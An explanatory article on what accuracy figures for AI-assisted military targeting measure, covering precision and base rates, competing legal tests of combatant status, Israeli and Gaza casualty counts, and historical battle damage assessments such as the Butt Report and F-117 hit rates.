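# Ground Truth in Combat Targeting and What AI Accuracy Figures Measure

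## What does an accuracy figure need in order to mean anything?

An accuracy figure is the share of a system's answers that match the correct ones in a set of test cases. For software that reads handwritten postcodes, this is easy to measure because a person can look at the envelope. Armed forces now use related software to find tanks in satellite images, to sort telephone users into probable fighters and probable civilians, and to estimate how many bystanders a bomb will kill. The best-known accuracy figure for these systems is the 90 percent that journalists reported for Lavender, a program the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The value of such a figure depends on what the testers counted and how they knew the correct answers.

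Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets for the people who decide whether to attack. The idea is older than AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. That program follows a fixed rule, so anyone can check its answer with arithmetic. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large sets of examples, and often nobody can trace how they get from input to output. The practical way to learn how often they are right is therefore to test them on cases with known answers.

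When a decision-support system presents a civilian as a combatant, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) contrast this with an autonomous weapon, which strikes whatever it has misidentified unless something stops it. The software and the strikes therefore have separate error rates, and either can be higher.

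### One target, from detection to assessment

NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, *AJP-3.9*, sets out seven steps for attacking a target that appears at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The American manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), has the same sequence without "exploit". *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, takes a fictional man called Christo through a similar chain. Airwars wrote it as a criticism of military AI, but it is useful for seeing where the software is used.

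To find targets, an army's algorithms scan satellite images for changes. They flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army then tracks every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text message, and software translates part of it as "launching soon". At this stage, *JP 3-60* allows several verdicts on a detection, including "not a target" and "unknown", and an unknown goes back for more searching.

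Fixing a target means establishing what and where it is. The result is a "positive identification", which by NATO's definition gives reasonable certainty that an entity with a known function and location is a valid military objective. In the story, a program matches the SIM card to Christo, aged 30. Another program has already used call records, social media and cameras to score every resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army. Christo has a seven, and the system classes everyone with seven or more as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it, and confirms the rating.

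Tracking keeps the target under observation and records the routine of nearby civilians. A drone over the community centre shows four people loading trucks. Its software labels the cargo as large boxes or crates, and labels the people as military-aged males based on their size and gait.

Doctrine calls the approval step "target". Staff check the legal limits and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian property. *JP 3-60* does not allow the decision to rest on the casualty estimate alone. Decision-support systems can also help at this step, for instance by proposing a munition. After the strike, the attacker estimates what it damaged or whom it killed. This is called battle damage assessment, and Blanchard and Bruun list it among the tasks that AI can assist.

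Before anyone fires at the community centre, at least five programs have each assessed something different: changes in an image, the meaning of a sentence, the ownership of a SIM card, a person's membership of an army and the contents of a video. Each program could have its own accuracy figure, but none of those figures would measure the accuracy of the attack.

### Counting right and wrong answers

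The terms used to describe accuracy figures come from statistics and medicine. Ground truth is the actual state of affairs that a system's output is supposed to match, such as whether Christo is a member of the opposing army. A label is the answer someone has recorded for one case, whether or not that answer is correct. The reference standard is the source of the labels, such as an analyst's judgement or an inspection on the ground.

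*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of reporting rules for studies of medical tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. It uses "gold standard" only for a method free of error. Most studies have no such method, and according to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, they can then show only how well the test and the reference standard agree. If analysts label the data for a targeting system, "90 percent accurate" means that the software and the analysts gave the same answer in nine cases out of ten. Both may have been wrong in some of those cases, and errors in the labels can push the measured figure above or below the system's true accuracy.

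Suppose for now that the labels are perfect. In an invented territory of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 are fighters. A classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Not fighters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 48,500 | 75,500 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 921,500 | 924,500 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

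Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, which here is (27,000 + 921,500) / 1,000,000, or 94.9%. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags, which is 27,000 of 30,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which is 27,000 of 75,500, or 35.8%. So nearly two out of three people on the list are not fighters, even though the system's accuracy is almost 95%.

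The figures are compatible because non-fighters greatly outnumber fighters. The base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the category sought, is only 3%, so 5% of non-fighters is more people than 90% of fighters. Most of the accuracy comes from the 921,500 non-fighters whom the system correctly left unflagged. A program that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 97%. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which is 99.99999 percent accurate and useless.

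Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of non-fighters whom the system flags. Then

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

With r at 90% and f at 5%, precision depends entirely on b. If 30% of the population were fighters, precision would be 88.5%. If 0.3% were, it would be 5.1%, and about 19 of every 20 people flagged would be non-fighters. The software is the same in each case. A test on an artificial sample hides this dependence. Given 1,000 fighters and 1,000 non-fighters, the same classifier flags 900 fighters and 50 non-fighters, for a precision of 94.7%.

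Many classifiers first produce a score, like Christo's seven, and then use a threshold to turn it into a yes or no. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between kinds of error. Suppose the operators of the invented system raise theirs until it flags 60% of fighters and 0.5% of the others. The list shrinks to 18,000 fighters and 4,850 non-fighters, and precision rises to 78.8%, but the system now misses 12,000 fighters instead of 3,000. Lowering the threshold makes the list longer and misses fewer fighters, but reduces precision.

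Accuracy counts a missed fighter and a wrongly flagged civilian as equal errors, though hardly any commander, lawyer or civilian would. The Department of Defense warns its testers about this sort of mismatch and believes the wrong metric can do more harm than none. It also warns them about scores that combine precision and recall into a single number, because for most real missions some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable whatever the combined score.

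### Five claims that share one word

So far "accuracy" has had its statistical meaning. In public argument about targeting, people use the word more broadly and often conflate accuracy with harm reduction. Advocates of Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, claim that it made targeting more accurate and that it reduced harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds evidence for neither claim. People use "accuracy" for at least five different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

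In the oldest sense of accuracy, a weapon is accurate if it lands where the crew aimed it, even if they aimed at the wrong house. The evidence is the distance between the aim point and the point of impact, which engineers can measure on a test range and analysts can often measure from images of a crater. This is the sense of "precision" in "precision-guided bomb", and it is unrelated to precision in the table above.

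Software makes a claim about an object when it labels something in an image, for example as a tank. Pomales (2023), in slides for the US research organisation MITRE, classes tank recognition as a perception task, which can be evaluated against ground truth because testers know what the system should output for a given input. They can park a tank in a field and photograph it. In combat, close inspection of the object or its wreck would show whether the label was right. But a correct label doesn't establish an object's military role. The software in Airwars' story may be right that the men are loading crates, but that doesn't show whether the crates hold rockets or flour.

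Another claim is that a person has the status the attacker ascribes to him. Combatant status depends on whether the law of war allows someone to be attacked because he belongs to a fighting force or is taking part in the fighting. No photograph shows that directly. Proving it would require something like an authentic membership record together with proof of the person's role, or reliable observation of what he was doing at the time. Call records and online contacts are clues to status, but if a system scores people on those clues, the same clues cannot also prove that its scores are right.

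Even a correctly identified fighter may not be at the place struck. Confirming that he was there requires observation up to the moment of impact or identification of the dead afterwards, and a later sighting of him alive would refute the claim. A phone's position is weaker evidence because it shows only where the phone is. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that an Israeli system known as "Where's Daddy?" relied on phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target was at a given place. A figure for how accurately another program chose the target would not include errors in locating him.

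The last claim is that the civilian toll matches the forecast. Testing it requires keeping the estimate made before the strike and comparing it with an independent count of the dead and injured that separates civilians from fighters. The forecast is a quantity, so the test should measure the size of the error instead of using the two-by-two table. Averaging the errors can hide individual misses. If staff forecast five civilian deaths for each of two strikes, and one kills nobody while the other kills ten civilians, the average error is zero even though each forecast was wrong by five. A forecast can also be accurate when the harm is great, as when staff forecast twenty civilian deaths and twenty civilians die.

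Success on one of these counts does not guarantee success on the others. If the claims about weapon, object, status and presence were each true in 90% of strikes on a man in a vehicle, independently of one another, all four would be true in about 66% of them.

### Four questions for a reported figure

Anyone reporting an accuracy figure should name the task the system performed and the measure used. The task should be one of the five claims or a smaller job inside the chain, such as translation. The measure matters because a seller could call the invented classifier 95, 90 or 36 percent "accurate" by quoting its accuracy, recall or precision, and all three numbers would be correct.

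An accuracy figure depends on which cases the testers used. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a medical test's error rates vary with the setting and with how patients reach the test. A study whose only controls are healthy people may be a poor guide to performance in a clinic. The military counterpart is a trial that compares known commanders with obvious civilians and omits the hard cases, such as a fighter's brother who borrows his phone. Leaving out cases that nobody could label will also usually make the system look more accurate than it is. The figure needs a test date as well, because performance can change afterwards. The Department of Defense tells its testers to keep monitoring performance because the surroundings change and adversaries adapt.

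An accuracy figure should come with a description of its reference standard, the source of the correct answers. A reader needs to know who assigned the labels, what evidence they used, and whether they had already seen the system's output. Bossuyt and colleagues include that last item in their checklist for medical tests. Christo's analyst had seen the seven. If the army had counted his confirmation as a correct answer, its figure would partly have measured his tendency to go along with the software, which researchers call automation bias.

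An accuracy figure needs a stated threshold. A figure obtained at a threshold of seven out of ten does not hold at six, and a threshold chosen after seeing the results will tend to look better in the test than in later use. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to report the threshold, the reason for it, and the full cross-tabulation of test results against the reference standard. For a targeting system, that would mean publishing the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, from which anyone could calculate accuracy, precision and recall at that threshold.

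## Why can combatant status rarely be confirmed, even after a strike?

A table like that needs a correct answer for every case. Combatant status is a legal judgement about what a person was doing, or what role he held, at a particular time, so no sensor can record it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from the former US soldier Paul Scharre. A young girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and gave its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her. A drone would have filmed a child with goats, but her radio reports may have made her a lawful target until she stopped making them, when she would have regained her protection.

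In planned American strikes, military lawyers judge combatant status from intelligence that others have compiled, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Huston (2018), a military lawyer, starts by treating everyone as protected, then asks whether the person is a member of the armed forces, is a member of an organised armed group, or is directly participating in hostilities. Membership of a state's army is usually easy to establish, because states issue uniforms and keep personnel records. Armed groups often do neither, and a civilian who joins a single attack may leave no record.

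### The Red Cross test

In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published guidance on armed groups and civilians who take part in fighting. The guidance is not binding, but some armies take a similar approach. Some organisations that record war deaths do too, according to Every Casualty Counts' *Combatant status*.

Under the ICRC guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities by committing a specific act that meets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or protected people or objects. The harm must result directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation that the act is an integral part of. The act must also be designed to help one side at the expense of another. Firing a rocket at an army post meets all three. The civilian loses protection while preparing the attack, travelling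 to it, carrying it out and returning. He then regains it, though he may still be prosecuted.

Members of an armed group lose protection from attack for as long as they belong to it, even when they are asleep at home. The ICRC counts people as members only if they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding attacks. A recruit trained and equipped by the group to fight has such a role even before his first battle. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists do not have one unless they also fight, and people who buy, smuggle, make or repair weapons outside a specific military operation do not have one either. They remain civilians, although working near fighters puts them at greater risk of dying in an attack on someone else.

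The ICRC rejects family ties and "abstract affiliation" as tests of membership in an armed group because they are prone to error and abuse. It accepts uniforms, certain weapons and repeated participation in fighting as evidence.

### The American test

The US Department of Defense uses a broader test. Its *Law of War Manual* permits attacks on people who are "formally or functionally" part of an armed group at war. One reason, according to a US Army and Marine Corps handbook, is that the group may assign any member to combat at any time. Both passages appear in *Targeting Non-State "Mixed Groups"*, published by Articles of War, a law blog at the US Military Academy.

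Functional membership can include support work such as logistics and intelligence. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group* lists the manual's possible signs of membership, including rank, documents, access to a safehouse closed to outsiders, and travel with members to remote places. Someone who substantially supports the group's operations may count as "constructively part of the group" without having joined.

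Krebsbach (2017), a US Marine lawyer, defends the broader test in *Totality of the Circumstances*. Krebsbach points out that most soldiers in a state's army, including those in supply units, are lawful targets at any time. Under the ICRC's test, people who do the same supply jobs for an armed group keep their civilian protection. Krebsbach thinks this rewards fighters for hiding among civilians.

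Just Security accepts the comparison with state armies but considers the manual's signs of membership too loose. Armed groups often govern territory, where residents may have little choice but to use the group's guesthouses or routes. Civilian officials who work with a state's army keep their protection, but the manual includes no similar caution for people in an armed group's political or social wing. Some of the manual's signs also come from court cases about detention at Guantanamo Bay, and the law allows a state to detain many people whom it may not kill.

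Better intelligence about a dead man's job would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether someone should lose his protection from attack for keeping a fighting force supplied when his work does not directly cause any particular harm.

### Three people, two labels

The two tests can give different labels to the same person.

| Person | ICRC guidance | US manual |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer in territory that an armed group governs | Civilian, unless the officer also has a continuous combat function | Possibly a member, if the work resembles a support role in an army |
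| Man who trained with the group, then returned to civilian life | Civilian unless the group calls him back to active duty | Possibly still a member, unless he has clearly shown that he left |
| Unpaid helper who smuggles weapons for the group | Civilian, except while taking part in a specific operation | Possibly "constructively part of the group" |

If a state has incorporated an armed police unit into its army, the ICRC does not count any of the unit's members as civilians, whatever their individual duties. An officer doing the same work in a separate civil force is a civilian. Domestic law makes no such distinction for an armed group's police, so an investigator would need to know whether the officer also fights, which his uniform and pistol don't show. The same difficulty affects civil defence workers, whom Lavender's training data reportedly included.

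The ICRC compares a former member of an armed group to a reservist, and accepts lasting physical distance from the group and a return to civilian life as evidence that he left. Under the US manual, he must demonstrate his departure "clearly and affirmatively" to the opposing forces, for example by joining a reconciliation programme and swearing loyalty to the government. The passage of time alone is not enough. Just Security doubts that someone who still lives under the group's rule could demonstrate his departure this way.

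Neither test depends on whether the helper is paid. The ICRC gives more weight to the purpose of a delivery. A helper who smuggles rifles into a general stockpile remains a civilian, but bringing rockets to a crew for a planned attack could make him a direct participant for that operation.

If a targeting program flagged all three people, every flag could be correct under the American test but wrong under the ICRC's. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, therefore separates the legal decision about which class of people an army may attack from the factual decision about who belongs to that class. A program could sort people into "members" and "others" without error and still mark civilians for attack if officers had defined membership too broadly. Wolf treats identification as a further step, in which the attacker establishes that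 the person at a given location is the one on the list.

### What happens when there is doubt

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" if there is doubt about whether they are one. The ICRC guidance extends the presumption to doubt about whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities.

The first edition of the US manual (2015) denied that any such presumption existed in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Department of Defense reversed its position in July 2023. Caroline Krass, its general counsel at the time, wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that under the new rule, people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. She added that commanders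 could still make timely decisions in good faith.

It is unclear how much doubt triggers the rule. Britain applies it only to "substantial doubt", and Norway's manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), an Articles of War post by two West Point law professors, criticises the American reversal and calls the rule's status in customary law unsettled. In a companion post under the same heading, a lawyer who has advised on targets complains that doubt almost always exists in targeting and that nobody has defined how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

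The presumption of civilian status governs what an attacker may do, without establishing who the person was. Analysts who record every unresolved case as "civilian" follow the legal rule, but some of their labels will be false.

Some American casualty counts may have used the opposite default. Donald Bolduc, a retired general, commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017. He told The Intercept that in Somalia, the military considered all military-aged males legitimate targets if it saw them with suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab in places it classed as supportive of the group. After a strike in August 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed four "terrorists". In its internal file, it assessed only two of the men as armed and linked three to al-Shabaab through unspecified "circumstantial factors".

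Africa Command disputed Bolduc's account but refused to describe its criteria, citing operational security. Amnesty International's Daphne Eviatar said the Department of Defense had "vehemently denied" treating men near al-Shabaab leaders as terrorists by default. One file and one former commander's account are not enough to prove a general practice, but they show that the word "terrorist" in a press release could rest on very thin evidence about an individual.

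### What evidence remains after a death

A strike destroys some evidence of combatant status. Investigators may still have documents, recordings, a body and people who knew the dead person, but each of these sources can mislead them.

A roster captured from an armed group is valuable because the group compiled it for its own use. But it omits anyone recruited after its last update, may still list people who have left, and may not distinguish fighters from clerks. Investigators must also match a name to a body, which is difficult when several people share the name or the body is under rubble.

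An intercepted call in which someone orders an attack is strong evidence of a combat role if analysts have identified the speaker. But the phone may have passed to a relative, and a translator may mistake a boast or a joke for a plan. Devitt also considers that an enemy might plant false data in an army's intelligence feed. Calls made after a death can be ambiguous too, because people in Gaza, for example, may call a dead man a "martyr" whether he was a fighter or a bystander.

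Armed groups sometimes name and honour their dead fighters. These announcements can be good evidence that a particular person was a fighter, but they are unreliable for counting deaths because a group may hide or delay news of its losses. Aizenberg (2026), a persistent critic of Hamas's figures, writes in *Everything You Need to Know About Gaza's Fatality Numbers* that Hamas first admitted to 48 dead fighters in the 2009 Gaza conflict and months later to between 600 and 700, which matched Israel's estimate. A group may also claim someone as a fighter who never fought, for prestige or to help his family.

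A rocket launcher beside a body suggests a combat role more strongly than a rifle does where households keep rifles for protection. Survivors can remove a weapon before investigators arrive, and soldiers who control the scene can falsely report one. The absence of a weapon is weak evidence that the person was a civilian, because a fighter at home is a lawful target even when he is unarmed.

Relatives know a person's job and habits, but they may not know about secret membership in an armed group, or may conceal it out of fear or in the hope of compensation. Their testimony can still be informative. Amnesty interviewed seven people about the August 2018 strike in Somalia. They described three of the dead as a businessman and two well-diggers, but some suggested that the fourth belonged to al-Shabaab.

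Military investigators often do not inspect the strike site or interview civilian witnesses. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* cites a review of 228 American investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in 16 percent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent. Africa Command interviewed no civilian witnesses for its 37 assessments of strikes in Somalia and Libya. Its spokesman said it lacked access to al-Shabaab strongholds and had other methods.

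Evidence of a person's status is useful only if it would probably have looked different if their status were different. Devitt gives the example of a soldier who takes a man for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him. The soldier may be right, but the medical charity helps fighters too, so its presence is no reason to think the man is a civilian. A funeral crowd or a contact in a phone can be equally uninformative about combatant status.

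### The Israeli database

The most detailed known attempt to establish the status of the dead in Gaza is a classified list kept by Israeli military intelligence. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, its Hebrew partner Local Call and the Guardian revealed figures from the May version of the list, which they had obtained. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the list named 47,653 people whom Israeli intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It assigned 34,973 to Hamas and 12,702 to Islamic Jihad, with a few in both.

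The database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and another 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 altogether. A source familiar with it said each death recorded as certain had a specific piece of intelligence attached. The list came from the groups' internal documents, which the journalists could not verify. They saw the totals but not the names or the supporting intelligence.

To estimate the civilian share, the journalists compared the 8,900 with the Gaza Health Ministry's toll at the time, about 53,000, which does not separate fighters from civilians. Subtracting 8,900 leaves 44,100 people, or 83.2 percent of the total. Subtracting only the certain deaths leaves 86.2 percent. "Civilian" here means anyone in the toll whom the database did not record as a dead member of either armed wing. Nobody assessed the 44,100 individually. The figure is also not an error rate for targeting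 software, since it includes bystanders and people killed in attacks that no software recommended.

Mohr (2025) raises five objections in *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom based on an analysis by Aizenberg. Three are that the database omits other armed groups, wartime recruits missing from the captured documents, and fighters whom the army killed but could not name. The investigation's own sources similarly thought the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because of unidentified members and people who fought without belonging to either group.

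The remaining objections are weaker or concern law more than fact. Mohr argues that members of the political wings should not be counted as civilians, but under the ICRC guidance a mayor or minister with no combat function is a civilian. Mohr also argues that the ministry's toll includes natural deaths and people Hamas killed. Removing them would lower the civilian share, but only slightly unless there were very many. The table shows the effect of some hypothetical corrections.

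| Assumption | Fighters killed | Total killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and probable deaths, as published | 8,900 | 53,000 | 83.2% |
| 3,000 deaths in the toll had other causes | 8,900 | 50,000 | 82.2% |
| 5,000 more of the dead were fighters | 13,900 | 53,000 | 73.8% |
| 20,000 more civilians died uncounted | 8,900 | 73,000 | 87.8% |

The result depends most on the number of unrecorded fighters. To reach the ratio of two civilians per fighter that Israeli officials had cited, about 8,800 more of the 53,000 would have to be fighters, which would roughly double the database's total. A ratio of one to one would require about 17,600 more fighters than the database records.

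Other errors could push the civilian share up. The ministry's toll is probably an undercount, and the civilian share rises if fighters make up less of the uncounted dead than of the counted dead. Some of the 8,900 may be missing from the ministry's toll, for instance because their bodies are in collapsed tunnels. Others may have left their group or held jobs that the ICRC would class as civilian. An opinion piece in The Forward stressed that the headline used the word "indicates" for what the data shows about the proportion of civilians, which is weaker than "proves". "Indicates" fits the evidence, but "at least 83 percent" in the investigation's own headline is too strong.

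The army gave two different answers. It did not dispute the findings in its response to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which first approached it in late July, and described its count as a complex process using information from forces on the ground and many intelligence sources. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its response and called the figures incorrect and inconsistent with the data in its systems. It also said it cross-checked several sources, including documents from the armed groups. It gave no alternative total, and a spokesperson did not immediately explain why the answers differed.

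### Totals that rose and fell

Israeli officials had already given many other totals in public. +972 Magazine collected them.

| Date | Source | Fighters reported killed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Senior security official | Over 10,000 |
| December 2023 | Military assessment given to the government | 7,860 |
| February 2024 | Army spokesperson | 13,000 |
| A week later | Army | 12,000 |
| August 2024 | Army | 17,000 |
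| October 2024 | Army | 14,000 "with high probability" |
| November 2024 | Prime Minister Netanyahu | Close to 20,000 |
| January 2025 | Outgoing chief of staff | 20,000 |

The number of people killed in a war cannot fall, so the drops must come from corrections, different definitions or different methods. A security source told the journalists that the method had changed. Early in the war, the army relied on commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. The estimate of 17,000 came largely from these reports, and the army's Southern Command kept it without a list of names. The intelligence database replaced these reports with person-by-person analysis.

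Field reports are a weak reference standard because the people who label the dead also killed them. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former army ombudsman, said that commanders inflated their counts because the army treated enemy deaths as a measure of success. A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. The army spokesperson said that one division had killed 200 terrorists in the Netzarim Corridor, but the newspaper Haaretz found that only 10 of them could be verified as Hamas operatives.

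The other 190 were not necessarily all civilians, since some may have been fighters whom nobody could identify. These samples of Israeli reports were not random, so their proportions cannot be applied to the 17,000. But they do show that a unit's report of a dead "terrorist" did not reliably confirm that the person was a combatant.

The named list is better evidence for the people it includes. Officials from Hamas and Islamic Jihad told the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada in December 2024 that they had lost about 6,500 members, including political ones, which gives some support for the list's scale. The agreement is notable because the two sides have different incentives, but it does not independently confirm every label. The database draws on the groups' own documents, and the groups have reasons to understate their losses.

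### Counts published in 2026

By July 2026, neither the Israeli government nor the army had published comprehensive figures for fighters killed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October*. The newspaper estimated from partial official numbers that civilians were at least 60 percent of the people the army killed in 2023 and 2024. It thought the share was substantially higher between January and October 2025. The estimate for 2023 and 2024 depends on official totals from years when the army relied heavily on commanders' reports.

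*Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (The Guardian, 2025) reports separate data from Acled, an organisation that tracks political violence, indicating that about 15 of every 16 Palestinians killed by the Israeli military since March 2025 had been civilians. That is about 94 percent, but it covers only one phase of the war, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 83 percent figure for the period up to May.

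Newer Israeli figures cover the ceasefire that began in October 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported at least 420 fighters killed by July 2026. *Israel har dræbt omkring 500 terrorister under våbenhvilen i Gaza* (Confino, 2026), published in the Danish newspaper B.T. in late September, gave an army figure of about 500. The Yeshiva World's *Civilian Casualty Ratio In Gaza Drops Below 1:1* cited a figure of about 550 from Israel's Channel 13.

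The Jerusalem Post concluded that fewer than half of the people the army had killed during the ceasefire were civilians. It compared the 420 fighters with a UN estimate of about 1,000 dead, which would mean that 58 percent of the dead were civilians. The newspaper noted that Hamas had reportedly killed "dozens or more" of the 1,000. But with 420 fighters, the civilian share falls below half only if the army killed fewer than 840 people. The conclusion therefore requires that others killed more than 160 people or that the number of fighters was higher.

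Another claim in early 2026 was that Hamas had admitted losing 50,000 fighters. Aizenberg, despite rejecting Hamas's casualty figures, corrected this claim, explaining that the statement behind it promised compensation to 50,000 of the families worst affected by the war and did not mention fighters' deaths.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF intelligence chief*, Israel's intelligence chief told ministers in 2026 that two-thirds of the attackers who entered Israel on 7 October 2023 were dead and 2,000 remained. This implies about 4,000 deaths, but it covers only participants in one attack and cannot replace a total for the war. The figure also does not establish the legal status of those killed. Under the ICRC test, a civilian who joined the attack without belonging to an armed group would have regained protection from attack afterwards, though he could still face trial.

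Estimates of Hamas's remaining strength are even less useful for counting dead fighters. The Yeshiva World's *Hamas Still Has 25,000 Terrorists, Including 2,500 Nukhba Terrorists* reported an Israeli estimate that Hamas's armed wing had shrunk from 35,000 members before the war to 25,000. American intelligence had earlier estimated that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war. If all three numbers were right, about 25,000 people had left the armed wing, but that total would include prisoners, deserters and the badly wounded as well as the dead.

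## How reliably do armed forces know what a strike destroyed?

Damage to a bridge is physical, so it should be easier to establish than whether a dead man was a fighter. Commanders use battle damage assessments mainly to decide whether to strike again, but officials and manufacturers also use them as evidence that a weapon works. Later checks have often confirmed less damage than the attacker first reported.

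### From a hole in the roof to an effect on the war

The American targeting manual, JP 3-60, divides damage assessment into physical damage, functional damage and the effect on the wider target system. Suppose an air force bombs a transformer station that powers an air-defence headquarters. Analysts compare images from before and after the strike and report the physical damage, which is a hole in the roof and two burnt transformers.

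They then estimate whether the station can still deliver electricity and how long repairs would take. The size of the hole is a poor guide, because a station can keep working without its offices but stop if it loses one small switch room. Before bombers attacked a plant in the Second World War, photo interpreters worked with industrial engineers to learn how it functioned.

The last step in assessing a strike on a power station that supplies an air-defence headquarters is to judge whether the enemy's air defences work less well. If the headquarters has diesel generators, even destroying the station completely may have no effect on them.

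Claims about the American F-117 stealth bomber in the 1991 Gulf War treated these steps as one. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, said that F-117s struck 37 important targets in the first 24 hours and so collapsed Iraq's air defences. The General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, checked this against military records. Its report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), found that the F-117s hit only 57 percent of those targets on the first night, even by their own unit's count. About half of the 31 hits that figure was based on lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. Iraq's air defences were weaker afterwards but kept operating, and many other aircraft had attacked them too.

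### What the evidence can show

Satellites and reconnaissance aircraft can photograph craters, collapsed roofs and fallen bridge spans, but not what lies beneath rubble or inside a tunnel. A neat hole in a roof may mean that the bomb exploded deep inside or failed to explode. Cockpit video can show the moment of impact if the target stays in the frame, but smoke may hide the result. Weather interferes with both photographs and video. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, clouds covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time, according to *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND.

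Intercepted signals are better evidence of whether a target still works. A radar that stops transmitting may be broken, and an officer may complain by radio that his telephone lines are dead. But crews also switch off working radars to avoid attack, and an officer who suspects the enemy is listening may lie.

Inspectors on the ground can look inside a building, test whether machinery runs and tell a plywood tank from a steel one. From 15,000 feet, a burning decoy can look like a burning tank. Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* reported that NATO troops who entered Kosovo after the bombing found dummy tanks. But inspectors usually need control of the territory or the owner's permission, and by the time they arrive, someone may have repaired the damage or towed the wreck away.

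### The Butt Report

At the start of the Second World War, Britain's Bomber Command relied on its crews' reports of what they had bombed. By 1941 it was fitting bombers with cameras that took a photograph when the bombs left the aircraft. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared 633 of these photographs from June and July 1941 with the crews' claims. Only about one in three of the aircraft whose crews said they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

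The proportion was two in three over French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the industrial Ruhr. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. A crew that bombed the wrong place in the dark usually had no way of knowing, so the false reports were not necessarily dishonest.

Five miles is also a lenient standard. A circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles, and a bomber anywhere inside it counted as having reached the target. The photographs showed where the aircraft was and did not measure damage.

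Senior officers called Butt's statistics faulty and commissioned another study. It used the damage to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns, but this was not evidence that British crews could find them. Postwar research supported Butt, finding that 49 percent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

### The F-117's hit rate

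After the Gulf War, the Department of Defense told Congress that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and hit the target with 1,634 of them, or 80 percent. The F-117 wing's own analysts counted the hits by watching the cockpit videos after each night's missions. GAO examined the wing's database, interviewed pilots and analysts, and viewed a sample of the videos.

The database contained 1,677 reported hits. For 360 of them, it gave a distance by which the bomb had missed its aim point, in one case 164.5 metres. There was no video for 96 hits, and for 69 the video was poor or did not show the impact. In 49 cases the analysts' remarks, such as "Hit on wrong bunker", contradicted the reported hit. Some hits had more than one of these problems, so the total in doubt was 535, or 32 percent.

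Much of the conflict arose because the wing changed its definition of a hit. In peacetime training, it treated an impact more than three feet from the aim point as a gross error, and a bomb without video as a miss. During the war, it counted a hit whenever its officers thought the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. The wartime standard was partly reasonable, because half of the hits with a recorded miss distance landed within about five metres of the aim point, close enough to wreck a radar. But the Air Force had told the public that a bomb on the right building counted as a miss if it struck the wrong spot.

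GAO estimated that the true hit rate was between 55 and 80 percent. The lower figure excludes every doubtful hit, although GAO thought some of them were probably real.

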